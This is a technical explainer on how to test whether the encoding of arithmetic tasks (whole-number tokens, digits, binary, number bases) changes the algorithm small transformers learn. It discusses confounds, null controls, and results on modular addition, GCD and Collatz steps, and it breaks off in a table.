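# How to test whether the input encoding changes the algorithm a neural network learns

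## Task, encoding and learned algorithm

An encoding is the rule that turns the items of a task into the symbols a neural network reads or writes. For example, the number 37 can be encoded as one symbol, as the decimal digits 3 and 7, or as the binary string 100101. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers, have recovered the procedures that several small networks use for arithmetic. Most of these studies used only one encoding, so they don't show whether the same network would have learned the same procedure from another encoding of the same task.

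In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr used a supermarket cash register to distinguish what a system computes from how it computes it. The register computes addition, and the laws of addition hold whether one writes the numbers in Arabic, binary or Roman numerals. How it adds depends on two choices: a representation for the input and output, and an algorithm that gets from the input to the output. Marr considered the physical device last. He added that the choice of algorithm often depends heavily on the representation, though a fixed representation often still allows several algorithms. An engineer makes both choices for a cash register, whereas for a neural network an experimenter chooses the representation and training finds the algorithm.

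### Tasks, notations and tokens

A task is a function f from questions to answers, defined without reference to any notation. For instance, addition modulo 113 maps two numbers between 0 and 112 to the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. An input encoding, in(x), writes each question x as a string of symbols, and an output encoding, out(y), does the same for each answer y. A network has solved the task if it turns in(x) into out(f(x)) for every question x. Both encodings must give different items different strings, because merging two questions or two answers would change the task.

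The symbols are tokens, the entries of the network's fixed vocabulary. Here are five ways to write 37:

| Encoding | Tokens for 37 | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One token per number | `37` | 1 |
| Decimal digits, highest first | `3` `7` | 2 |
| Decimal digits, lowest first | `7` `3` | 2 |
| Binary digits | `1` `0` `0` `1` `0` `1` | 6 |
| Remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7 | `1` `2` `2` | 3 |

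The last row works for the numbers 0 to 104, each of which has its own triple of remainders.

The input and output can use different encodings. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, give the example 347 + 231 = 578. With one token per number, the question takes four tokens (two numbers, a plus sign and an equals sign) and the answer takes one. With one token per digit, the question takes eight and the answer three. An experimenter can also combine the two, using one token per digit in the question and a single token for the answer, or the reverse.

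Tokenization, the step that cuts a written string into tokens, is only part of the encoding, which also includes the notation in which the string is written. If every number is a single token, the notation makes no difference, because a token is just an entry in a list whether it is printed as 37 or 100101. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on tables of operations in this way. They pointed out that multiplication of nonzero remainders modulo a prime p is then the same learning problem as addition modulo p − 1. Every nonzero remainder is a power of one suitable number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the two operations differ only in the names of their symbols. The same holds for division and subtraction, which needed about the same amount of data in the paper's experiments. Digit tokens would break the equivalence, because a number's digits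 expose some of its arithmetic properties and renaming the numbers scrambles this information.

The learned embedding is the vector, a list of numbers, that the network assigns to each token. Training sets its values, whereas the encoding is chosen before training starts and does not change. The literature uses "representation" for both. Marr means the notation, while interpretability researchers usually mean the vectors inside the network.

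### How a small transformer computes

Most of the networks in this research are small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network's input has three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign.

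The network looks up an embedding of 128 values for each token and adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each position that later layers read and add their results to. The attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its four heads computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then copies a weighted mixture of their information to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then processes each position separately through 512 units that output zero unless their weighted input is positive. Finally, the unembedding turns the vector at the equals sign into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

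Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to raise the probability of the correct answers. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. If an answer has several tokens, the network produces one per pass and adds it to the input before computing the next. The output encoding therefore determines how much of the answer the network must compute in a single pass, which is one reason to vary it separately from the input encoding.

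### What reverse engineering involves

A network's learned algorithm is the series of steps it uses to turn input into output. Reverse engineering the network means stating those steps and showing that the trained weights carry them out. Nanda and colleagues found that their network arranges the numbers around circles and adds by rotation, which later authors call the clock algorithm. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied networks that add ordinary numbers digit by digit. They found an algorithm closer to school arithmetic, in which the network sums each column and computes the carries separately.

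The first tool is often a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some quantity off the internal activations of an already trained network. In *Convergent Evolution*, for example, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a number's remainder modulo T from its embedding. They reported accuracy corrected for guessing, (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For remainders modulo 10, an accuracy of 55% gives 0.5. The correction matters when the quantities probed under different encodings have different numbers of possible values.

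A successful probe shows that a quantity is available in the activations, but the network may not use it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the quantity is absent. Baeumel and colleagues caution that probes measure whether a classifier can decode information, which may be present in a form the classifier misses.

Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes all or part of an activation. When Nanda and colleagues removed the wave components that make up the circles, performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95% of components instead, it improved slightly. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. Quirke and colleagues swapped activations between sums that differed in one decisive carry, which flipped the answer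 digit that depends on this carry. Control swaps between sums of the same class did not change the digit.

A complete enough account of a network's behaviour can also identify its algorithm. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. For example, an earlier one-layer network that Quirke and colleagues discuss gave 0901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001. A procedure that looks for a carry only in the neighbouring column would make this error, because it misses a carry that passes through two columns.

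A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour. In one five-digit addition network, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The reduced network retained 94% of the original accuracy, while random sets of 48 components retained none.

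Two networks can have different circuits and the same algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which applies Marr's scheme to AI, places circuits at the level of physical implementation, one level below the algorithm. Quirke and colleagues found the required sub-steps in a valid order in all 27 of their accurate networks that could add, but the attention heads that performed them varied. Comparing these networks head by head would therefore show differences unrelated to the algorithm.

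The time of measurement also matters because of grokking, in which a network first memorises the training data and generalises only later, often suddenly. Power and colleagues, who introduced the term, trained a network on half of all cases of division modulo 97. It fitted those cases in under a thousand steps but took close to a million to reach the same accuracy on the rest. Nanda and colleagues later found that the general mechanism forms gradually, before test accuracy jumps. If networks trained with different encodings go through these stages at different speeds, comparing them at one fixed step can make a difference in timing look like a difference in the final algorithm.

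### The encoding effect

A run is one network trained once, with one random seed and one set of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. With a different seed, the same encoding may produce a different algorithm, or no general algorithm. For example, Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums up to 999 with one token per number, using two seeds for each of two optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight updates). When trained with the optimizer AdamW, the network eventually generalised for one seed but never did for the other.

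Training runs with the same encoding can learn different algorithms, so encoding A has a distribution of learned algorithms over runs, P_A, and encoding B has a distribution P_B. The encoding effect is the difference between P_A and P_B when the experimenter holds everything else fixed or averages over it. For a single algorithm, such as rotation, the effect is the fraction of A-runs that learn it minus the fraction of B-runs that do. For a numerical outcome, such as the faithfulness of a circuit, the effect is the difference between two distributions of scores, which may have the same average but different spreads. Runs that never generalise should be counted too. Excluding them limits the comparison to successful runs, and the encoding may well affect which runs succeed.

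A single run per encoding is weak evidence about whether the encoding changes the learned algorithm. Suppose that under both encodings, half the runs learn rotation and half learn a second algorithm. The encoding then has no effect, but an experimenter who trains one network per encoding will see two different algorithms half the time and could easily attribute the difference to the encoding.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

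People who say that an encoding "matters" may mean that it makes networks learn the task faster, learn a different algorithm, or learn a cleaner mechanism. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The claim about speed concerns the number of training steps or the amount of data a network needs. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) gave the pretrained language model T5 the same numbers written in seven ways. After training on 1,000 examples, the model given ordinary decimal numbers failed completely at adding numbers with five or more digits. Labeling each digit with its power of ten brought accuracy close to 100% for up to 15 digits. With enough training data, however, every form reached 97% or more. This is strong evidence that the encoding affects how easily a network learns when data are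 scarce. It is not evidence about the algorithm, because the networks could reach these accuracies whether they learned one procedure or seven.

The claim that the encoding changes the algorithm is harder to establish, and there are reasons to expect either answer. Marr's remark that algorithms depend on representations suggests an effect. But Marr also described general-purpose computers that take in decimal numbers, convert them to binary, calculate, and convert back. A network could do something similar in its first layer, and then the encoding would change the conversion but not the core computation. Some difference in the conversion is unavoidable, because a network that receives 37 as two tokens has to combine them somewhere. The claim is therefore only interesting if the core computation differs too.

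Nanda and colleagues found that a network given one token per number learned to add using rotations, while Quirke and colleagues found that networks given digit tokens learned to use carries. This contrast does not show that the encoding changed the algorithm, because the studies also differed in task, depth and training data. Nanda and colleagues used modular addition, one layer and a small fixed training set. Quirke and colleagues used ordinary addition of numbers with at least five digits, two or three layers and a constant supply of fresh examples. Any of these differences might account for the different algorithms.

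A cleaner mechanism is, roughly, one that researchers can describe more briefly or more completely, or that recurs in more runs. These measures need not agree, and a low score on any of them is ambiguous. In addition with numbers of up to nine digits, split into several tokens, Fu and colleagues found that probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 off the embeddings almost perfectly under both optimizers. In their single-token networks the same probes stayed near chance. This may mean that the single-token networks had a messier mechanism, or that they had a tidy one which does not use those remainders. (The two set-ups also differed in the size of the numbers and in how often the training examples repeated.)

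Any combination of the three claims can be true. Under two encodings, a network might learn the same algorithm but learn it sooner under one, or it might learn different but equally tidy algorithms in the same number of steps.

### What a single encoding leaves open

Separating the task from its encoding matters because existing explanations of trained networks could partly describe their encodings. Nanda and colleagues gave their networks one token per number, and Quirke and colleagues used digits. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how small transformers learn four arithmetic tasks, also used digit tokens but varied the order of the output digits. Each study can support conclusions about its task under its own encoding, but none shows how much of the mechanism would stay the same if the numbers were written in a different notation.

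Papers on larger models often don't report how inputs and outputs are encoded, which makes the problem harder to see. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found that 11 stated how the models they evaluated split numbers into tokens, while another 83 compared models that split numbers differently and did not mention the difference. They recommend that researchers name the output tokenization a model was trained with when making claims about how it represents structured outputs. The same caution applies to the input encoding of the small networks discussed above, at least until someone has varied it and found that the algorithm stays the same.

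## What else changes when the encoding changes

Digit tokens make sequences longer and the vocabulary smaller than whole-number tokens do. Either change could affect what a network learns, whether or not the digits reveal any arithmetic. Such changes are confounds. When two arms of an experiment (its conditions, usually one encoding each) differ in a confound, that confound is a rival explanation for any difference between their networks.

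The table compares three encodings of addition modulo 113 for Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, which reads two numbers and an equals sign. All numbers within each encoding have the same width, so 37 is 037 in decimal and 0100101 in binary.

| | One token per number | Decimal digits | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in question / answer | 3 / 1 | 7 / 3 | 15 / 7 |
| Positions the network processes | 3 | 9 | 21 |
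| Vocabulary, with equals sign | 114 | 11 | 3 |
| Embedding and unembedding weights | 29,184 | 2,816 | 768 |
| Attention weights per head | 6 | 45 | 231 |
| Chance of guessing the answer | 1 in 113 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 128 |

(The second row leaves out the last answer token, which the network writes but never reads.)

### Sequence length and position

With binary digits, the network processes 21 positions instead of 3. This gives it more places to hold intermediate results, but attention also has to combine information from more tokens. An experimenter can match the lengths by adding filler tokens to the shorter sequences. For example, *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) uses a fixed vocabulary of 80 and pads or cuts every sequence to 100 tokens. In the table's example, 18 fillers would bring the single-token arm up to 21 positions. Fillers that attention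 ignores give the network no extra room for intermediate results. If attention can reach them, the network may use them for that purpose, and the arm no longer tests the encoding in its ordinary form.

The encoding can also change what information a token's position carries. When each digit is a token and numbers have no leading zeros, the fourth token is the units digit 8 in 7 + 58 but the tens digit 5 in 37 + 58. A digit's place value therefore can't be determined from its position alone. This problem doesn't arise when each number is a single token.

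Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026), in *Effective Context in Transformers*, proved that this kind of ambiguity can have a cost that no amount of training removes. They studied sequences in which each symbol depends only on the previous k symbols, and replaced every symbol with M smaller ones, which they call fragments. They then compared the best possible predictor that sees the last w symbols with the best one that sees the last Mw fragments, a window of the same nominal span. The second predictor's loss is never lower, and the excess is the sum of two terms:

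- The context deficit arises because a window that ends inside one symbol cuts off the beginning of another. It vanishes when w is greater than k.
- The phase ambiguity is M × I(phase; next fragment | window). The phase is the fragment's place within its symbol, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the phase would help to predict the fragment.

For example, suppose a fair coin produces the symbols a and b, and we write a as 00 and b as 01. Predicting each symbol directly has an average loss of one bit. Now suppose a predictor uses only the last two binary digits. After 00, the next digit could either start a symbol, in which case it must be 0, or finish one, in which case it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best prediction after 00 therefore gives 1 a probability of 1/4, and the predictor's average loss is about 1.31 bits per symbol.

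The theorem covers only predictors whose sole input is a sliding window. A small arithmetic network usually has a learned vector for each position, so writing all numbers with the same width removes the ambiguity. The drawback is that many numbers need leading zeros. In the table's decimal encoding, 100 of the 113 numbers start with 0.

### Vocabulary, parameters and compute

The rest of the one-layer network has about 197,000 weights, so the embedding and unembedding make up 13% of the single-token network and less than half a percent of the binary one. Larger models have the same problem. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) examines 14 language models that are identical outside their embeddings, yet range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because of vocabulary size alone. In a separate group of eight models with about 350 million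 parameters, English performance rose with vocabulary size (a correlation of 0.93), but the embedding table also grew from 17 to 201 million weights, which could explain the improvement equally well.

One way to equalize parameter counts across encodings is to give every network the same joint vocabulary, but this doesn't equalize the number of weights that matter for the task. Baeumel and colleagues gave all their networks the same 1,003 tokens: the integers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a padding token. The networks that read and wrote digits never used the tokens for 10 to 999. They had to learn to give these tokens low scores, and the corresponding input vectors had no effect.

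Another remedy is to use fixed input vectors, so that a larger vocabulary adds no trainable input weights. Bochkov (2026) tried this in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, using a language model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Each token's input was its 16-bit binary number, repeated 64 times to fill the 1,024 values the network expects. This removed 67.1 million trainable weights, about 12.5% of the total, while the tokenizer, layers, output weights and training recipe stayed the same. Bochkov set aside the held-out documents before tokenization, so they were the same in every arm.

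Over three seeds, mean perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 2.44 with learned vectors and 2.36 with fixed codes. Perplexity varied by nearly 5% between seeds within each arm, more than the 3.3% gap between the arms. This is decent evidence that fixed codes work at this scale, but very weak evidence that they work better than learned vectors. Bochkov also did not add weights elsewhere in the network to replace those removed, so the arms differ in total size.

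Fixed binary codes would give the single-token arm the same structure that the binary arm is supposed to test, because the codes for numbers such as 36 and 37 differ in a single bit. Drawing a random vector for each token and freezing it should avoid this. Bochkov lists fixed random codes among the controls that the study lacks. Neither kind of fixed input code equalises the output weights.

Compute per example also grows with sequence length. The binary network applies its MLP layer 21 times per example, compared with 3 times for the single-token network, and computes nearly 40 times as many attention weights. The experimenter can equalise compute by training the single-token network for longer, but that network then passes over the training data more often.

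### Training examples, passes and the split

Nanda and colleagues' training set had about 3,830 examples. If each network is trained on one million positions, the single-token network gets about 87 passes over these examples and the binary network gets about 12. The binary network's training might then end before it generalises, because a network that groks generalises long after it has fitted the training data. Giving both networks the same examples in the same order removes this confound but leaves compute unequal.

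The number of distinct examples can also change if the experimenter fixes the number of digits instead of the set of numbers. There are 100 two-digit strings in base 10 but only 16 in base 4, so a task on pairs of numbers has 10,000 possible examples in base 10 and 256 in base 4. It is safer to choose the numbers first and then encode them in each base.

The same rule applies to the train/test split. If a dataset contains both 7 + 58 and 007 + 058, a split by strings can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, although they are the same question. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a transformer on modular arithmetic in two artificial "languages" with no tokens in common. They used the same random 30% of number pairs for training in both languages.

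The same train-test split can be harder under one encoding than another. If the experimenter withholds every pair that contains 37, the single-token network never trains on the token 37 and so learns no useful vector for it, while the digit network still trains on 3 and 7 in other numbers. A random split of pairs avoids this problem, because each number appears in 225 ordered pairs and about 68 of them land in a 30% training set. However, a random split doesn't test the networks on new numbers, where digit encodings may have a real advantage.

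### Chance and the work of each output token

Baeumel and colleagues point out that, for three-digit results, random guessing succeeds 1 time in 10 on each digit token and 1 time in 1,000 on a whole-number token. The chance of guessing the whole answer is the same under both encodings, but a network that always gets the units digit right and guesses the other two scores 40% per digit and 1% per answer. Scores are comparable across encodings only if an answer needs every token right to count as correct, and scoring this way hides partial progress.

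In the table's example, even chance accuracy on complete answers differs between the encodings, because 887 of the 1,000 three-digit strings don't stand for any number below 113. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.0 bits per answer with decimal digits and 6.8 bits with single tokens. An experimenter can restrict guesses to valid answers when scoring, or report the chance level separately for each encoding.

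Changing the encoding can also change the loss before any learning has happened. Language-model researchers often divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) showed that this measure, bits per byte, still gives some tokenizers better scores before training. For an untrained network that gives every token the same probability, it equals tokens per byte times log₂ of the vocabulary size. On English web text, this product was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, changing the vocabulary of such untrained networks moved bits per byte between 4.34 and 10.00, while accuracy stayed at 22.95%. The paper also proved that no metric can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions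 get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. For small tasks where every question can be tested, accuracy on complete answers is probably the better main measure.

Changing the encoding can change what the network must compute for each output token, and this difference is the hardest to remove. To write 605 as the answer to 347 + 258 in one token, the network has to compute all three digits in a single pass. If it writes one digit per token, starting with the lowest, the first output is 5, which depends only on 7 + 8. When it starts with the highest digit instead, the first output is 6, which depends on the carries from both lower columns.

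Baeumel and colleagues probed their digit networks at the equals sign, before the network had written any of the answer. With the lowest digit first, a linear probe read the second answer digit with an accuracy of 0.11, about chance. With the highest digit first, accuracy rose to 0.29. The order of the digits changed what the network had to prepare in advance, although the vocabulary and length were the same. The only clean way to match the arms is to give them all the same output encoding, as crossed experiments do. This isolates the input encoding but leaves out the usual case, in which the input and output encodings change together.

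### Choosing what to hold fixed

An experimenter cannot match everything at once. In the table's example, the binary arm needs about seven times as much compute to train on the same number of examples, so with equal compute it gets about a seventh as many passes. Adding filler tokens to the single-token arm can equalise both, but it alters that arm. Length and vocabulary also constrain each other. A sequence of n positions with V possible symbols at each can distinguish at most Vⁿ numbers, so encoding 113 numbers with two symbols takes at least seven positions.

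Changing the encoding also changes sequence length and vocabulary, so there are two effects to estimate. The total effect includes everything that follows from the switch, such as longer sequences and fewer weights. The second effect is what remains when the experimenter holds length or compute fixed. Someone choosing an encoding for practical use will mostly care about the total effect, but testing whether digits lead to a different algorithm because of their arithmetic structure requires estimating the second.

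Two sets of language models show the choice between matching training tokens and matching training text. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer, with the same starting vector for any token that several tokenizers share. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which corresponds to about 100 GB of text for a byte-level tokenizer and 471 GB for Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer. They considered matching the text but thought it worse, because the number of training steps strongly affects performance and some models would have been under-trained. Meister instead trained models with 85 tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, these models still range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters and from 9.0 to 10.5 billion training tokens.

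For claims about learned algorithms, training each arm on the same examples until its accuracy stops changing seems the better default. Unequal compute then matters less, though it may still have some effect. An additional arm that uses fillers can show whether a difference remains when lengths are equal.

### A fixed-width bottleneck

Another approach is to let the encodings differ in length but compress each input into a vector of the same width. Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026) did this in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* for text encoded as subword tokens, bytes and pixels (small patches of an image of the text). They used human-translated sentences in 13 languages, with the same 701 for training and 204 for testing in each language. A shared six-layer encoder read the sequence, and one attention step compressed its output into a single vector of width D. They trained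 separate networks for 15 widths from 256 down to 1, with five seeds each, and plotted performance against D.

No encoding was best at everything. In a group of five languages that use the Latin alphabet, with D at 256, the results were:

| | Tokens | Bytes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the sentence's written form | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Finding its translation | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

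The first row depends heavily on the width, D. At a width of 8, bytes scored 0.34, pixels 0.30 and tokens 0.10, so the ranking from a comparison at one width could have depended on the width chosen. In a third task, classifying the topic of a sentence, tokens scored 0.47 and bytes 0.26.

The bottleneck equalizes the capacity available after encoding, but not the amount of computation before it. An average English sentence took 42 tokens, 129 bytes or 29 patches, and a byte network needed about three times as much compute per sentence as a token network. Each run trained until validation performance stopped improving, so the number of epochs varied. Total size ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 million parameters, mostly because the token networks had large embedding tables. These extra parameters may partly explain why tokens did better in topic classification. In the written-form task, each network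 had to recover its own embedded input, so the target also changed with the encoding. The study is good evidence that encodings affect which information survives compression, but it did not examine how the networks computed their answers.

### Matched task families

Small arithmetic tasks can be matched more closely than text tasks. A matched task family is a set of tasks that compute the same abstract function and differ only in one chosen feature of the encoding. Power and colleagues pointed out an equivalence that provides such a family, since multiplying nonzero remainders modulo 11 is the same as adding modulo 10 with the elements relabeled. On division by 11, 2⁷ leaves 7, 2⁶ leaves 9 and 2³ leaves 8, so 7 × 9 = 8 modulo 11 corresponds to adding the exponents, 7 + 6 = 3 modulo 10.

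Addition modulo 10 and multiplication modulo 11 are indistinguishable with one token per number, but they differ with binary digits. In addition modulo 10, the last binary digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two inputs. It is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplication modulo 11 has no such rule, since 3 × 3 = 9 and 7 × 9 = 8 both multiply odd numbers, but the first answer is odd and the second is even. If the networks behave alike with single tokens and differently with binary digits, the likely cause is how the digits relate to the operation.

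Random codes provide a similar control within one task. The experimenter takes the 113 decimal strings from 000 to 112 and shuffles them among the numbers, so that 37 might be written as 104. This removes only the arithmetic structure of the strings. Length, vocabulary, compute, chance accuracy and the frequency of each digit at each position stay the same. Shuffling the existing strings is important because drawing new ones from all 1,000 three-digit strings would change the digit frequencies.

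A shuffled code may be much harder to learn. The network has to memorise which number each string stands for, and if it never generalises, there is no general algorithm to compare. Any one shuffle might also be unusually easy or hard by chance, so an experiment needs several shuffles.

### Renaming tokens as a null control

A null control is an arm in which the true effect is zero. For encodings, renaming the tokens provides one. Suppose one arm learns addition modulo 113 with one token per number, and a second arm learns the same table after a random renaming π, under which 37 becomes 80, 58 becomes 4, and so on. The two arms have the same distribution of learned algorithms, for the following reason:

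1. Take any starting state of a network in the first arm. Moving the input and output weights of each token t to the token π(t) gives a starting state for the second arm.
2. If initialisation draws every token's weights independently from the same distribution, both starting states are equally probable.
3. On corresponding examples, the two networks compute the same scores under different names. They have the same loss and the same gradients, and a standard optimizer makes the same updates.
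4. After any number of steps, the second network is still the first one with its tokens renamed.

Every run in one arm therefore has an equally probable twin in the other, with the same accuracy curve and the same algorithm. Any difference between the arms must be noise or a bug. Using the same seed doesn't normally produce the twin, because the seed assigns starting vectors by token name. If the experimenter also moves the starting vectors and the training examples, the two runs should agree up to rounding error, which is a useful check of the code.

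Experimenters have to undo the renaming before they compare the networks. If they look for circles by arranging the vectors in the order of their new names, they will find the circles in the first arm but miss them in the second.

The argument covers renaming tokens, which is not always the same as renaming numbers. With decimal digits, swapping the tokens 3 and 8 everywhere is harmless, but writing the number 37 as 104 changes which numbers share digits. The argument also fails for pretrained embeddings, such as those of the T5 model Nogueira and colleagues used, because the vector for 7 already reflects how that symbol appears in text.

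Fixed binary codes break the symmetry too. Bochkov trained a third arm in which one fixed, invertible transformation scrambled the bits of every code, and its mean perplexity was 2.39. This arm tests whether the choice of code matters, so it is not a null control. It also used only one scrambling, and its networks trained on about 5% fewer tokens than those in the other arms.

Some renamings leave the addition table true. Riemenschneider and Frank showed that for a prime p these rename each input x as kx + δ and each answer x as kx + 2δ, where k is not zero and all arithmetic is modulo p. For example, modulo 5, with k = 2 and δ = 1, the fact 1 + 3 = 4 becomes 3 + 2 = 0, which is also true. There are 12,656 such renamings for p = 113, so addition alone does not determine which token means 37.

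This affected what the two-language networks learned. When the answer to a question in one language was read from the other language's output scores, accuracy was 0.011, barely above chance (0.009). The languages still shared most of their internal computation, since removing the directions that held one language's answers cut accuracy in the other by 0.989. If the network's input and output vectors for each number must be the same (tied), δ has to be zero, and zero becomes the only number with a fixed identity. For questions whose answer is zero, the most common cross-language reading was zero in 35 of 40 cases with tied vectors and in 1 of 40 without.

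An experimenter should make the same choice about weight tying in every arm. Comparing two networks' vectors for 37 is a poor test of whether they use the same algorithm, because the vectors can differ even when two sets of tokens share a mechanism.

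## Sweeps over number bases, judged by inputs and outputs

Number bases are convenient encodings to compare because every whole number can be written in any base, and an experimenter can add an arm by changing one setting. In a small sweep in 2021, Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model T5 on 1,000 additions of numbers with up to 15 decimal digits, marking each digit's place value. Accuracy was 99.9% in bases 2 and 3, 99.3% in base 10 and 97.6% in base 19. Without pretraining, accuracy was zero in every base.

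The same paper's comparison of written forms in base 10 suggested one reason the form matters. T5's tokenizer might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, so the network has to learn how many digits each token stands for.

These results concern only accuracy. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) also looked for rules that predict a network's answers, both right and wrong.

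### Greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton trained four-layer transformers to compute it for pairs drawn uniformly from 1 to a million. Each network read the two numbers and wrote the answer in the same base, with one token per digit. The training program kept generating new pairs, so a network almost never trained on the same pair twice.

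A random pair has a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), so a network that always answers 1 is right on about 61% of pairs. Charton therefore also used a second test with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, and counted how many of these GCDs the network got right.

Three rules described the answers in every base:

1. The network gives the same answer to almost all (99.9%) pairs with the same GCD.
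2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest number from rule 2 that divides both inputs.

For example, the GCD of 30 and 45 is 15. In base 10 the numerals end in 0 and 5, which shows that 5 divides both numbers but not whether 3 does, so the rules give 5. In binary the numerals are 11110 and 101101, and the final 1 shows that the second number is odd, so the rules give 1. In base 30 the last digits are 0 and 15, both multiples of 15, so the network should get the right answer.

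Testing divisibility by higher powers of a prime requires more digits. To test whether 4 divides a decimal number, for example, you need its last two digits. Charton reports that the networks learned only tests that use the last two digits. This fits the results in base 210, where the network learned 4 but not 8, and in base 420, where it learned 16 but not 32, but in base 10 the network also got 16 right, and that test needs four digits.

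The rules also predict accuracy. A prime p fails to divide both numbers with probability 1 − 1/p², and the network is right when no prime outside the base divides both. If it has learned all powers of the base's primes, its accuracy should be 6/π² times the product of p²/(p² − 1) over those primes. The table compares this prediction with Charton's results. (Its last two columns come from a different training distribution, described below.)

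| Base | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy | Correct GCDs up to 100 | Accuracy, log-uniform training | Correct GCDs, log-uniform training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 | 94.4% | 25 |
| 6 | 91.2% | 91.5% | 19 | 96.9% | 39 |
| 10 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 | 97.6% | 48 |
| 11 | 61.3% | 61.8% | 2 | 97.4% | 43 |
| 30 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 | 98.2% | 56 |
| 31 | 60.9% | 61.3% | 2 | 97.2% | 44 |
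| 420 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 | 98.1% | 59 |

(Charton's appendix combines the primes with a different formula, which gives 88.6% for base 10. This seems to be a mistake, as the formula above follows from the probabilities and fits the results much better.)

Bases 30 and 31 have vocabularies that differ by one digit and numerals of nearly the same length, yet their accuracy differs by 33 percentage points. Network size doesn't explain the gap. In base 30, a one-layer network with 0.3 million parameters reached 93.3%, and a 24-layer network with 714 million reached 93.4%. In base 31, every size scored about 61%. This is strong evidence that the divisors of the base matter, rather than some side effect of changing the base.

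### How training data changes the effect

With uniform sampling, 90% of the training numbers are above 100,000. Charton also trained networks on log-uniform numbers, which are as likely to have one digit as six. Both numbers were below 100 in 11% of these training pairs. When tested on the same uniform pairs as before, networks in every base reached between 94% and 99% accuracy, and the gap between bases 30 and 31 shrank to one percentage point.

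The networks still answered with the largest divisor they had learned, but they now learned primes that do not divide the base. In base 10, the network had learned 3 by epoch 25, 7 by epoch 220 and 11 by epoch 750 (an epoch is 300,000 examples). Some rankings of bases also reversed. With uniform training, networks got 19 GCDs right in base 6 and 2 in base 11, but with log-uniform training they got 39 right in base 6 and 43 in base 11. An encoding effect measured with one training distribution may therefore be much smaller, or reversed, with another.

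Chance also affects which divisors a network learns. In large bases, networks sometimes learned small primes late in training, even with uniform data. In base 2401, which is 7⁴, one run learned 2 at epoch 39 and 3 at epoch 346, while another learned 3 at epoch 117 and 2 at epoch 399. So at epoch 200, the two runs computed different functions although they had the same encoding.

### Long Collatz steps

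In the Collatz sequence, (3n + 1)/2 follows an odd number n, and n/2 follows an even one. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained networks on a longer step that starts from an odd number, applies the first rule until the result is even, and then halves it until it is odd again. From 19 the sequence runs 29, 44, 22, 11, so the answer is 11. If the first loop takes k steps and the second takes k′, the answer is

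κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′.

Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine the loop lengths k and k′. The number of 1s at the end gives k, and the digits before those 1s give k′. For example, 19 is 10011 in binary, and both of its loop lengths are 2. Each additional step in either loop halves the share of odd numbers that need it, so a pair (k, k′) covers 1/2^(k + k′) of odd numbers.

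They trained one network for each base from 2 to 57 on about 300 million examples, with n up to 10¹². As before, each network read and wrote the same base. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Of the 28 even bases, 27 reached at least 88%, whereas most odd bases stayed below 80%. Many of the odd bases stopped at the same few levels:

| Loop lengths (k, k′) added | Binary endings added | Share of inputs covered so far | Bases that stopped here |
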